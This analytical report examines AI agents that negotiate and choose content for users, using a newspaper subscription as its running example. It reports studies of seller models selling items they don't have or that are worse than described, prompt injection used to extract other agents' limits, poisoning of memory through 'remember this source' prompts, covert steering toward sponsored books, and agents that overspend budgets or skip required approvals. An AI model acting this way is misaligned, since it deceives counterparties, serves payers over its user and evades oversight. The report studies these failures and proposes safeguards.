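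Ratings didn't make the sellers reliable. All five models sometimes tried to promise one item to several buyers, although they were instructed to list only what they owned and to describe it truthfully. In about 15 per cent of the tested sellers' deals, both sides confirmed the sale of an item that was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller had stated. When sellers were instructed to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33 per cent. It reached 55 per cent for GPT-5.4 but rose only from 13 to 16 per cent for GPT-5.5. Wang and colleagues didn't run the same market without ratings, so the results can't show how much worse it would have been.

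False boasts about reputation failed, however. In the three 30-day markets, agents sent or posted 282 claims about reputation that the platform's records didn't support, and no other agent acted on any of them. An assistant may find such claims easy to dismiss when it can quickly check the real ratings. Nobody keeps a comparable public record of how often a newspaper's pitches are true, so the assistant would have to build its own.

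Some of these problems can't arise with articles. A newspaper can promise the same investigation to a million readers and deliver it to all of them. But it can still exaggerate how good the investigation is, as a seller might when listing a scratched phone as "like new".

The scoring would also have to change. A meal without live music counts as worthless in Bansal and colleagues' market, but an article that answers half of a reader's question still has some value. The assistant also chooses six articles for a briefing rather than one dinner, so a bad choice wastes a few minutes of the reader's time and leaves five other articles. If the articles aren't behind paywalls, the assistant can read all forty without asking any publisher's agent about them.

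## When the two agents bargain

An assistant that accepts the first offer it receives never finds out whether the seller would have taken less. Newspapers often could, because serving one more digital subscriber costs them almost nothing. The two sides can also bargain over more than price. A newspaper might include access to its archive, or charge less to a reader who commits for a year, shares a reading history or watches advertisements. Most experiments on bargaining between agents use groceries, second-hand goods, cars or houses. Their results apply better to buying a subscription, which has a price, than to choosing a morning's articles.

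### The range between 5 and 12

Suppose the local newspaper lists its subscription at $15 a month. The resident would pay up to $12, and the newspaper would accept $5 rather than lose the reader. These limits are their reservation prices, the worst price at which each side would still agree. Both sides gain from any price in between:

resident's gain = 12 − price

newspaper's gain = price − 5

The two gains always add up to $7, so the agents are bargaining over how to divide it. At $8.50, each side gains $3.50. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) uses this even split as a benchmark. It is John Nash's bargaining solution, the price at which the product of the two gains is largest, but real agents may agree on a different price.

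Terms other than price can change how much the two sides have to share. Suppose a one-year commitment is worth $2 a month to the newspaper and costs the resident 50 cents in lost flexibility. The newspaper would then accept $3 and the resident would pay up to $11.50, which leaves $8.50 to share instead of $7. Trading data can reduce the total. If the resident's reading history is worth $2 a month to the newspaper but the resident would need $3 to part with it, trading it loses $1 a month overall. An assistant that compares only prices would still accept a $1.50 discount for the history and leave the resident $1.50 worse off. The assistant also needs to put a price on the resident's attention. A discount of $2 a month for watching a one-minute advertisement every day pays the resident about $4 an hour.

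### What the opening figure does

Anchoring is the influence of an initial number on later judgements. If the newspaper's agent opens at $11, the assistant opens at $4 and both concede at the same pace, they meet at $7.50. If the agent opens at the list price of $15, they meet at $9.50. Neither side's limit has changed, but the resident pays $24 more a year. An agent that opens at $15 with everyone has given the assistant no evidence about the lowest price it would take, so the assistant should ignore that figure when making its counteroffer.

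Language models agree to higher prices when the seller opens high. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents haggle over 161 items from a dataset of online bargaining. They sometimes told the seller to open above its target price. This raised final prices with all four models tested, by amounts that work out at 26 to 44 per cent of the gap between the buyer's and seller's targets. In one example, the seller wanted $2,550 for an apartment and the buyer wanted to pay $1,530. Opening at $2,750 instead of $2,550 raised the final price from $2,150 to $2,450.

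Warning the buyer about the tactic helped GPT-4o only slightly. It helped reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, much more. OpenAI's o1 lost half as much to anchoring when warned, and the open model QwQ lost nothing. Reasoning models are now common, so anchoring may have less effect now. But even GPT-5.4 usually got a poor deal in the Microsoft tests described earlier, where the seller always opened too high.

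### If the newspaper learns the 12

A newspaper's agent can ask the resident's assistant for the most the resident would pay. A buyer looking at a used car asks the seller a similar question in a test item from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026): "What's the lowest you'd actually take?" If the assistant truthfully answers $12, the newspaper's agent can quote that price and refuse to go lower. The resident's gain then drops from $3.50 a month under an even split to nothing, a loss of $42 a year.

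In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) measured this loss in simulated disputes and sales, such as refunds, medical bills and rents. The other side followed fixed rules, and once it learned the user's limit, it offered exactly that and held firm. A careful scripted agent captured 70 per cent of the available gain on average, but adding one sentence that stated the limit cut this to zero. Liu then tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Depending on the model, they revealed the limit in 2 to 80 per cent of episodes. In nearly half of the agreements they reached, the models broke a duty to the user, for example by revealing a secret or accepting terms without the required approval. Liu did not test the leading closed models, and the models that can reason at length had that feature turned off or set low.

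Language models acting as sellers often fail to use what they know. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, bargain with copies of themselves over cheap groceries. When the seller knew the buyer's limit and the buyer didn't know the seller's, the buyer still took between 58 and 70 per cent of the total gain. These buyers often opened below the seller's limit, while the sellers asked for modest prices at first and conceded more.

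Sellers may not always be this gentle. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model to maximise its profit as a seller, one training method pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average by dealing. A newspaper could also use a few lines of ordinary code, without training a model, to find any limit the buyer states and quote it back, as Liu's scripted opponent does.

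An assistant can also give the limit away without stating it. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 shop for headphones for invented customers. Some instructions gave no budget but described the customer, for example as a graduate student for whom "every dollar matters" or as a serious audiophile. Others gave only a budget and an order to keep it secret. Another copy of the model then read each conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay. For each extra dollar in the limit the researchers had assigned to the customer, the estimate rose by a dollar when the instructions described the customer and by 21 cents when they gave a secret budget.

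Deleting the personal details from the conversations barely helped, because the assistant's questions revealed what kind of customer it represented. The researchers wrote the customer descriptions to suggest different spending levels, so real people may be harder to classify. But an assistant that asks a newspaper about its archive on water bills and its alerts for one district has probably shown that its user is keen.

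The offers themselves are another clue, as *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) points out. If the assistant offers $4, then $8, $10 and $11, it halves the distance to $12 each time, and the newspaper's agent can work out where the series ends. The paper proposes adding random variation to the offers.

A simpler protection is to keep the $12 figure from the program that negotiates. The assistant could give that program a limit of $9 and require it to get approval before going higher. If the program reveals that limit and ends up paying $9, the resident still gains $3. This adds a step whenever the newspaper won't accept $9. The payment system has to enforce the approval, because some of Liu's models skipped that step when nothing stopped them.

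### Agents that break the budget

Keeping a limit secret doesn't help if the assistant ignores it. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy electronics, vehicles and houses from each other. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Buyers' budgets ranged from 20 per cent above the retail price to 20 per cent below the wholesale cost. At the bottom of that range, no sensible deal exists and the buyer should walk away.

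Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, went over budget in 11.8 per cent of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3 per cent. The rates for the other models ranged from 0.4 to 4.8 per cent. Models overspent only when the budget was below the retail price, so the risk fell on the users with the least to spend.

Generous budgets led several models to pay more than the retail price, often after the seller had asked for the budget and quoted a figure close to it. Their prompt included an instruction not to reveal the budget unless necessary. This would be like the resident allowing up to $18 and the assistant paying $17 for a subscription that anyone could buy for $15. Buyers with large budgets also got smaller discounts, with a gap of almost 9 percentage points between the largest and smallest budgets. Part of that gap may be unavoidable, since a buyer with little money can only accept low prices.

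Overspending seems to be mainly a problem of weak models. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which simulates supply contracts, the flagship models made no irrational agreements and missed only about 1 per cent of the total gain available. That figure doesn't measure how the gain was split between the two sides. Small models will probably stay in use on phones because they need little computing power, but ordinary software can stop them from overspending. The payment system can block any payment above the user's limit or the public price, even if the model has agreed to it.

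### Does the user with the weaker agent lose?

Stronger models get better deals, though how much better depends on the experiment. When Zhu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, one of their strongest bargainers, play both roles, the buyer got 6.1 per cent off the retail price. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the discount was 3.0 per cent. Compared with DeepSeek-R1, three weak models paid 1 to 2 per cent more as buyers and took in 7 to 14 per cent less as sellers. These figures come from the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, and expensive houses dominate the averages.

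The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer's model moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when the seller was GPT-3.5, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when the buyer was GPT-3.5. If subscriptions work the same way, a newspaper gains more by upgrading its agent than a reader does by upgrading an assistant.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real possessions for 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed the employees in December 2025 about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents had a budget of $100 per employee, and the employees couldn't step in once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent announced that it could spend up to $100 on a bicycle and still bought one for $65, which fits the finding that model sellers are slow to exploit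 a buyer's limit.

Anthropic ran three more copies of the market without exchanging the goods. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the small Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus paid $2.45 less than Haiku as a buyer and got $2.68 more as a seller. The average price was about $20, so a Haiku buyer's disadvantage was roughly 12 per cent, which would be about a dollar a month on an $8.50 subscription. Anthropic says the estimate may be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

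### Does that user notice?

Employees mostly did not notice a difference between the deals Opus made and the deals Haiku made. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. With so few people, the survey could have missed a moderate preference. But these employees could compare the results of all four markets before ranking them, while a newspaper reader would see only one price.

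An assistant's own rating of a deal is not a reliable measure of how well it bargained. Takenami and colleagues had their agents fill in a satisfaction questionnaire after each deal. In 32 of the 50 cases they examined, GPT-4o buyers gave higher scores when the seller had anchored with a high opening price, even though anchoring had raised the final price. They suggest that talking the seller down from a high opening price looks like a success to the buyer. An operator could give its users a better measure by showing them what its other users paid for the same subscription.

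### Warm or tough?

The evidence is mixed on whether a user who can't choose a stronger model can make up for it with better instructions. In Project Deal, employees who told their agents to bargain hard didn't get significantly better prices. But *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment by Imas and others that suggests instructions do matter. Outcomes varied more when people wrote the prompts for negotiating agents than when people bargained with each other.

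*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test in which every agent ran on the same model, GPT-4o mini. The researchers invited 253 people to write instructions for the agents, then ran about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a lease and a job. Another model scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and competitive tactics). Warm agents reached more deals but got less from each one, while dominant agents got more from the deals they reached.

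The better style for the resident depends on whether there is another newspaper to turn to. Suppose a warm agent closes 90 per cent of deals with a gain of $3, and a cold one closes 70 per cent with a gain of $3.50. If only one newspaper covers the district, the warm agent is better, with an average gain of $2.70 against $2.45. If the resident can turn to an equally good second newspaper when talks with the first fail, the cold agent is better, with an average gain of $3.19 against $2.97.

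The best all-round entry instructed its agent to work out its goals, its walk-away price, the other side's likely priorities and a strategy before bargaining, and to keep that analysis secret. It reached a deal 81 per cent of the time and claimed more value than 93 per cent of its rivals. The entry that claimed the most value used prompt injection to make other agents reveal their positions, and those agents rated it among the worst to deal with. Vaccaro and colleagues tested single encounters, but subscriptions come up for renewal, and a newspaper could remember an assistant that had tricked its agent. Newspapers' agents could use the same trick on assistants.

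### Should the assistant bargain at all?

An assistant that refuses every negotiable offer can't leak the resident's $12 limit or fall for an anchor. But it also won't subscribe at the list price of $15, so the resident gives up a possible $42 a year and the newspaper loses a reader it would gladly have accepted at $8.50. People seem to want the service, since 46 per cent of those Anthropic asked said they would pay for an agent like the one they had used.

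The savings may be small, though. DeepSeek-R1 got a 6 per cent discount when it bargained with a copy of itself. On a $15 subscription, that is about 90 cents a month, which wouldn't bring the price within the resident's limit. A conversation also exposes the assistant to attack. When Liu's scripted opponents slipped an instruction into a message, models followed it in 5 to 57 per cent of episodes. And if most assistants haggle, newspapers have a reason to raise their list prices to leave room for discounts, in which case readers whose assistants don't bargain would pay more.

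The assistant can get much of the benefit without a conversation. It can ask several newspapers for one final quote each, on a form with fields for price, length of commitment and data required, and choose among them. Because it makes no counteroffers, it is much less likely to reveal the 12, and each newspaper has to worry about being undercut. If only one newspaper covers the district, it doesn't have that worry, and a yearly negotiation by a program that has been given 9 instead of 12 is probably worth the risk.

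## Persuasion that carries over to later tasks and other agents

An assistant that turns down a newspaper's offer has still read the newspaper's arguments, which may stay in its context or notes. Suppose that on Monday a newspaper's agent tells the resident's assistant that its paper is the only reliable source on local spending, and the assistant declines to subscribe. That conversation may still change the briefing the assistant compiles on Friday.

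Monday's pitch could have changed the assistant's statements, so that it now names a different newspaper when someone asks which is reliable. It could have changed something like the assistant's beliefs, shifting the probabilities it gives to the possible answers without changing its answer. Or it could have changed the assistant's actions, such as which articles it picks. Only a changed action affects the resident directly, and the other two changes don't reliably predict it.

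### An argument about Mars, then a web search

Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuasion on one subject changes how an agent does unrelated work, an effect they call persuasion propagation. They first had the agent choose between two opposing claims, for example on whether the first Mars missions should limit the risk to human life. Another model then wrote one sentence arguing for the side the agent hadn't chosen. The agent had to say whether it agreed, restate the position in its own words and name something it would consider if the topic came up again. The researchers then asked for its choice again and gave it an unrelated task, either writing code that passes a set of tests or researching a question such as how to quit smoking.

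One comparison group had a neutral exchange of the same length, and another had no exchange. The table gives averages per run for gpt-4.1-nano, the small model used in the main experiments.

| | No exchange | Neutral exchange | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research time, seconds | 83 | 61 | 96 |
| Searches | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Pages visited | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Websites visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
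| Coding time, seconds | 21 | 51 | 25 |
| Code revisions | 6.1 | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| Average size of a revision | 8.3 | 5.0 | 7.9 |

Compared with the neutral exchange, persuasion lengthened web research by 56 per cent, raised the number of websites by 16 per cent and halved coding time. But most of these differences come from the effect of the neutral exchange itself. Agents that had a neutral exchange finished their research faster than agents that had no exchange, which explains nearly two thirds of the gap in research time. Compared with no exchange, persuasion added about 13 seconds of research and hardly changed coding time.

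The effect also didn't depend on whether the argument worked. Agents that switched sides spent 95 seconds on research, compared with 98 seconds for agents that didn't. Smaller comparisons in the same study gave conflicting results. If some of the effect is real, it seems to come from the argument being in the conversation, so declining a pitch wouldn't prevent it.

Switching sides is poor evidence of persuasion. In a separate test, gpt-4.1-nano switched sides and kept its new position through eight unrelated questions in 52 per cent of trials without a persuasive tactic and 63 to 69 per cent of trials with one. Llama 3.1 8B did so more often without persuasion than with it.

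Finished work can look normal because the user sees code that passes its tests, or a fluent report, but not how the agent produced it. When another model graded the research reports from 1 to 5, those by persuaded agents scored 0.2 lower on average than those by agents that had no exchange, a difference too small to notice in a single report. Readers might also miss the bigger problem that every group averaged fewer than three websites, although the instructions required at least five.

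### When the pitch and the later choice share a subject

A newspaper's pitch would be about the newspaper itself, so it would bear directly on Friday's choice. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this more direct influence in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked models for their positions before and after exposing them to persuasion or long texts on related subjects. They also gave the models tasks in which their actions implied a position, as choosing a vegan restaurant would.

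After ten rounds of factual arguments, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 73 per cent of cases and its action in 43 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its action more often than its stated position, in 38 per cent of cases against 27. Merely reading political texts led Gemini 2.5 Pro to change its stated position in 13 per cent of cases and its action in 26 per cent. An operator therefore can't tell whether a pitch has affected its assistant just by asking the assistant what it thinks of the newspaper.

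Stated positions shifted early in a conversation, but actions kept changing as it went on, which is another reason to keep conversations with publishers' agents short. Cutting out the relevant sentences may not be enough, because the shifts didn't consistently shrink when Geng and colleagues masked the sentences in the reading material most closely related to each question. But they took all their measurements straight after the exposure, so the results don't show how long the shifts last.

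### How one persuader moves a network

Some assistants divide work among helper agents, and a helper that reads a pitch can pass it on. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes 4,400 simulations of influence between agents. The researchers replaced each account in five real Twitter networks, of 18 to 42 accounts each, with a language model. One agent argued for a policy, such as a carbon tax, and the others read, commented, liked and reposted for ten rounds.

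After each round, the researchers asked every other agent how far it agreed with the policy, with seven possible answers. They recorded the probability the model gave to each answer and calculated a score:

b = p₁ × 0/6 + p₂ × 1/6 + … + p₇ × 6/6

where p₁ is the probability of the answer most opposed to the policy and p₇ that of the answer most in favour. Suppose an agent gives the neutral fourth answer a probability of 0.9 and the fifth 0.1. Its score is about 0.52. If the probabilities move to 0.6 and 0.4, the score rises to about 0.57, although the most likely answer is still neutral.

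With one persuader, between 69 and 83 per cent of agents in the four sparser networks moved towards its position by at least 0.1, depending on the model. In the densest network, only 22 to 52 per cent did. The researchers set each agent's starting score by its closeness to the persuader, so nearly everyone in the densest network began in agreement and had little room to move. The lower figures are therefore not evidence that dense networks resist persuasion.

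Adding a second persuader for the opposite side changed the outcome more clearly. Many agents swung back and forth, but average scores ended close to the score each model gives the policy without any context, so the topic and the model mattered more than which persuader spoke first. If rival newspapers' agents argue in front of an assistant, their effects may cancel out and leave it with the preferences it had from training, which can also favour some publishers.

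With two persuaders, seeing more of one side's posts was associated with movement towards that side in all four models. Over ten rounds, the association added up to between 0.16 and 0.32 on the scale from 0 to 1. It was smaller for posts relayed by other agents, at most about 0.05 in total. In Gemini 2.5 Pro, though, a relayed post from the opposing persuader was associated with as much movement as an original one. With a single persuader, extra posts had no consistent association with movement. The researchers didn't assign exposure at random, so these results don't show that the posts caused the movement.

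The agents' messages to each other showed little sign of any of this. Only 0.18 per cent openly reversed a position, and about 12 per cent softened one. An operator reading these messages would miss most of the changes in position.

The simulation provides only limited evidence about memory. The researchers measured each score while the agent could still see the posts, and they described the agent's current stance in its instructions, so some of the persistence between rounds was built in.

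| Study | Statement | Belief-like score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong and colleagues | Choice between two claims | None | Searches, pages and code revisions in unrelated work |
| Geng and colleagues | Position on a question | None | Choices that imply a position on the same question |
| *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* | Changes of view in messages | Probabilities of seven answers | Comments, likes and reposts, but no outside task |

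### From Monday's pitch to Friday's prompt

A pitch can reach Friday's briefing through memory only if the assistant reads it, saves something from it and uses what it saved. *MemHarmBench* (2026) separates these stages and notes that a saved instruction can still guide an agent after the original page is gone. According to *PersistBench* (2026), ChatGPT may extract memories at each turn of a conversation and Claude at the end of a session. Many assistants then put all their saved memories into the prompt of every new session, so a note about a newspaper would be in Friday's prompt even if it was irrelevant.

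Companies are already trying to add themselves to these notes. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that told assistants to remember a business or website, often as a trusted source. Most were built into "Summarize with AI" buttons, which open the user's assistant with a request already filled in. One prompt, from a financial blog, told the assistant to remember the blog as the "go-to source" for future conversations. These buttons target one user's notes, whereas TIME's theory that models store its advertisements is about copies that AI companies keep. Microsoft doesn't report how many of the attempts succeeded.

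Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, measured how saving a claim to memory affects an agent's later answers. A user made a doubtful claim, for example that throwing belongings away is never the right way to declutter. The researchers then wiped the conversation, opened a new session and asked for a related piece of work, such as a decluttering guide for a client. Across 16 models, later answers relied on the claim in 68 per cent of runs in which the agent had saved it and in 36 per cent of the others. Nothing from the first conversation remained in those other runs, so the 36 per cent isn't carry-over. Agents chose what to save, so the gap could partly reflect which claims they already accepted, but it was still 28 points when comparing runs of the same task.

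Newer models relied on the claim less often. GPT-6 Sol did so in about 14 per cent of runs, compared with about 62 per cent for GPT-5.5, averaged over two agent programs. But across the newest models from four companies, saving a claim more than doubled the rate, from 17 to 41 per cent. All these claims came from users. An assistant has good reason to record its user's views, so it might save a newspaper's claims less often.

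Writing a note can also overstate a claim. In 39 per cent of runs in the tests by Mao and colleagues, the note gave the claim more authority than the user had, and in 25 per cent it left out who had made it. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) found the same problem in two commercial memory products, which turned a remark that someone had mentioned Alice's promotion into an unqualified record that Alice had administrator access. Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved 81 per cent of requests based on such a record, whether or not it named a user as the source, but none when the record said "probably". In the same way, "the paper's agent called it the only reliable source on local spending" could become "the paper is the only reliable source on local spending", and the assistant would lose its reason to discount the claim.

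### Separate contexts, source labels and deletion

The form-filling program suggested earlier as a defence against prompt injection would also keep a pitch's wording away from the program that compiles the briefing, provided the operator discards the form-filling program's conversation after each pitch. None of these experiments tests this safeguard on its own. If the form-filling program wrote a free-text summary instead, it would become a relay like those in the Twitter networks.

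In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) simulated an office assistant over 60 sessions with six current models and planted false details, such as a wrong bank account, in documents the assistant read. Five of the six were commercial models, and these saved something to memory from 12 per cent of the planted documents worded as blunt commands and from 53 per cent of those worded as plain statements. A plain factual claim may therefore get into memory more easily than an obvious prompt injection.

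With no defence, between 2 and 93 per cent of the planted items later caused a wrong action, depending on the model. When the models were shown which notes came from outside documents, the rate fell to at most 1 per cent for four of them, but stayed at 15 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. When software also blocked actions based on such notes until the user approved them, the rate fell to zero for five models and 5 per cent for Llama. The user then had to answer one question or give one confirmation for each genuine outside fact the assistant needed.

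A briefing would get less protection than a payment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never used a labelled outside note to make a payment or send data, but it used such notes in 47 per cent of requests for a draft, and GPT-6.1 Terra did so in 94 per cent. Motwani's software blocks only requests that act on the outside world. Choosing articles is more like drafting, so an operator would need a further rule that a publisher's claims about itself cannot raise its ranking.

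Labels also have the limit that *Utility Under Attack* (2026) stresses: they record where a claim came from, not whether it is true. A prompt from a "Summarize with AI" button arrives as the user's own message, so a system that trusts everything from the user would trust it too. When Motwani's system combined a user's statement with an outside note, it treated the result as untrusted, and the assistant asked the user the same question again. A second source can help where labels can't. All three models that Kwon tested made every decision correctly when given a reliable directory to check the record against. For a newspaper, the nearest equivalent is a record of how its earlier articles turned out.

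A saved claim can stay in an agent's notes after someone tries to remove it. Mao and colleagues had users of one model, MiniMax-M3, ask it to correct or delete the saved claim. After two requests, about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes, although later answers relied on them no more often than if the agent had never saved them. In Motwani's test, withdrawing the planted documents removed every item saved from them if the notes recorded their sources. Without that record, at least two thirds of the saved items remained. Motwani didn't measure how many genuine notes were also removed.

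Even deleting a memory completely may not undo the effects it has already had. If Friday's briefing favoured the newspaper and the resident clicked on its articles, those clicks may have raised the newspaper's weight in the resident's profile. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording when each memory was made, what supports it and what it later influenced. With such a record, the operator could find those clicks and stop counting them.

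## When the assistant's operator is paid

The operator has to provide source labels, separate contexts and the other safeguards described so far, and it has less reason to do so when publishers pay it. In the worked example, the newspaper had paid the operator a dollar, so the assistant chose the investigation and the resident lost 60 cents. Such an assistant may judge every pitch correctly and still give bad advice, because it is instructed to favour whoever pays the operator.

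### A book adviser with something to sell

The most direct evidence on paid advice comes from an experiment with books, which are closer to articles than headphones are. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US to choose one book, which they expected to receive free, from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Software randomly selected a fifth of the books they saw and marked them as sponsored.

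The researchers split the participants into five groups of about 400. One group used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top without labelling them. People in the other four groups each chatted with one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which searched the catalogue and showed the sponsored books first. In one chat group the model described all the books neutrally, and in the other three it had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored ones. One of those three groups got a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. In another, the model also had instructions to hide what it was doing.

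After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let participants decide again. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no steering scored zero.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after the reveal |
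|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat, persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat, hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

People choosing at random would have taken a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. Replacing the search page with a chat made little difference to how often people chose sponsored books, but telling the model to promote those books more than doubled the rate. All five models complied, and the researchers found no significant differences between them. Only 22.3 per cent of people in the unlabelled persuasion group noticed any steering, though those who did could usually name the sponsored books.

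Labels reduced the rate by 5.7 points, which wasn't statistically significant. This doesn't show that labels are useless, because the standard errors are compatible with a drop of about 12 points or with none, and the researchers ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with new participants. The labelled group's detection score is also hard to interpret. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the model's advice, but some may not have counted openly labelled advertising as bias.

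### What the label didn't cover

The models praised sponsored books in superlatives and linked them to the reader's tastes. They also talked down the other books by adding caveats or describing them flatly, with no reason to read them. Readers were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model hedged about every unsponsored book and no sponsored one than when it treated both alike. The models chose their own tactics, so this is a correlation, but it suggests one reason why labels did so little. A label identifies the promoted book, but readers may still take the faint praise of its rivals as honest advice.

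It is harder to say how much the readers lost, because the test compared the book they chose with a dollar, not with the book they would otherwise have picked. Between 30 and 39 per cent of each group kept the book instead of taking the dollar, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models created genuine conviction, but readers might also keep a mediocre book if a model had talked them into overrating it.

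Suppose each of five books is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10 to a reader. On average, the best is worth about 8.3 and the others about 4.2 each. If the model persuades a reader who would have found the best book to choose one of the others, the reader loses about 4. Real readers can't pick so accurately from descriptions, so they would lose less.

The effect could be larger or smaller in real use than in the experiment. Participants didn't have to consider price and agreed not to look the books up elsewhere, which probably made them easier to persuade. But the software chose the sponsored books at random, while a real publisher would pay to reach the readers most likely to want its book.

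A morning briefing gives the user less protection than this bookshop did. Its readers could see unsponsored books alongside the sponsored ones and made the final choice themselves. An assistant that picks six articles from forty doesn't need to persuade the user, because it can leave the other 34 out.

### Measuring steering by travel agents

Travel-booking sites earn different commissions from different hotels and airlines, so they have a reason to make their assistants favour some over others. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) proposes an audit to measure any such favouritism.

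In Liu's simulation, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, acts as the booking site's assistant. It has instructions to "maximize platform commission", and it recommends a package and writes a message about it. Another model plays the traveller and scores the package for fit, trust, risk and urgency after reading the message. A formula then decides whether the traveller accepts. The traveller does so if

value − price + message effect ≥ required gain

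where

message effect = λ × (0.03 × fit + 0.015 × trust − 0.025 × risk + 0.01 × urgency) × budget

λ sets how much the traveller's impressions count, and a cap limits the message effect to a share of the budget. At the standard settings, λ is 1 and the cap is 5 per cent.

Suppose a traveller has a budget of $1,000 and wants a gain of at least $50, and the package offers a gain of $30. A sales message produces scores of 0.8 for fit, 0.6 for trust, 0.2 for risk and 0.3 for urgency. These add $31, bringing the total to $61, so the traveller accepts. After a plain message, fit is 0.2 and urgency is zero. That message adds $10, bringing the total to $40, so the traveller declines.

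Liu shows each simulated traveller the same package twice, once with the assistant's message and once with a bare statement of the price, commission rate and extras. When a larger Qwen model played the traveller, it accepted only with the assistant's message in 12 of 143 pairs and only with the bare statement in one, so the message raised acceptance by a net 7.7 percentage points. With Llama 3.1 8B, the effect was 3.5 points, but there were too few cases for it to be significant. In a larger sample of 270 pairs, the effect was 3.0 points and significant.

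Liu describes the result as 7.7 extra "commission-steered recommendations" per 100 sessions, but the result doesn't support that description. The assistant has the same commission instruction throughout, and the audit doesn't vary the size of the commission. It compares a sales message with a bare statement that also discloses the commission, so the sales message might have had as large an effect on an assistant told to serve the traveller. The simulator includes such an instruction, but Liu left it out of this comparison. Liu also kept only close decisions that a message could tip, so the rate for ordinary bookings would be lower.

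Both messages in the audit describe the same package, so the audit also misses the easiest way to earn more commission, which is to recommend a different one. The small model was also bad at selling. It refused or hedged in 55.9 per cent of its responses, by Liu's count, so a better model might steer users more.

An audit of a reader's assistant would have to cover which articles it selects. An auditor could give the assistant the same forty articles many times, with the local newspaper paying the operator in half the runs and a rival paying in the rest. If payment has no influence, each newspaper should appear as often when it pays as when it doesn't. Varying the payment from ten cents to $5 would show whether paying more gets a newspaper selected more often. The operator would have to cooperate, because an outsider can't change what the operator's systems record about who pays.

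### OpenAI's Sponsored Agents

OpenAI sells access to its users in a different way. On 16 September 2026, it announced Sponsored Agents, which let a person who clicks an advertisement in ChatGPT start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. The user can explain what matters to them, ask questions and follow a link to the business's website, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026). The conversation is labelled, and OpenAI describes it as "distinct from ChatGPT's independent answers" and separate from the user's original conversation. OpenAI is testing the agents with selected advertisers in the United States.

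Suppose the resident asks ChatGPT how the town spends its money. ChatGPT answers, and an advertisement for the local newspaper appears below. If the resident clicks it, the newspaper's agent can describe the water investigation and offer a subscription. The newspaper has paid for a chance to make its case, and the resident knows that the pitch comes from the newspaper. If the newspaper had instead paid OpenAI to have ChatGPT recommend the investigation in its answer, the resident would have mistaken a sales pitch for advice, as the readers in the unlabelled persuasion group did.

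The distinction depends on the advertisement having no effect on the answer above it. OpenAI says in its help pages that ads run on separate systems and that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" ChatGPT's responses. Even if advertisers cannot change an answer, OpenAI earns more when conversations turn to things people buy. In AdExchanger's *At its first ever Cannes OpenAI says we are clearly in the advertising business now*, an OpenAI executive says that about 20 per cent of users' questions have direct commercial intent, and also mentions questions that might lead to a purchase later, such as when to visit the Alps. If OpenAI trained ChatGPT on a measure that rises with advertising revenue, its answers could drift towards such topics without any advertiser asking.

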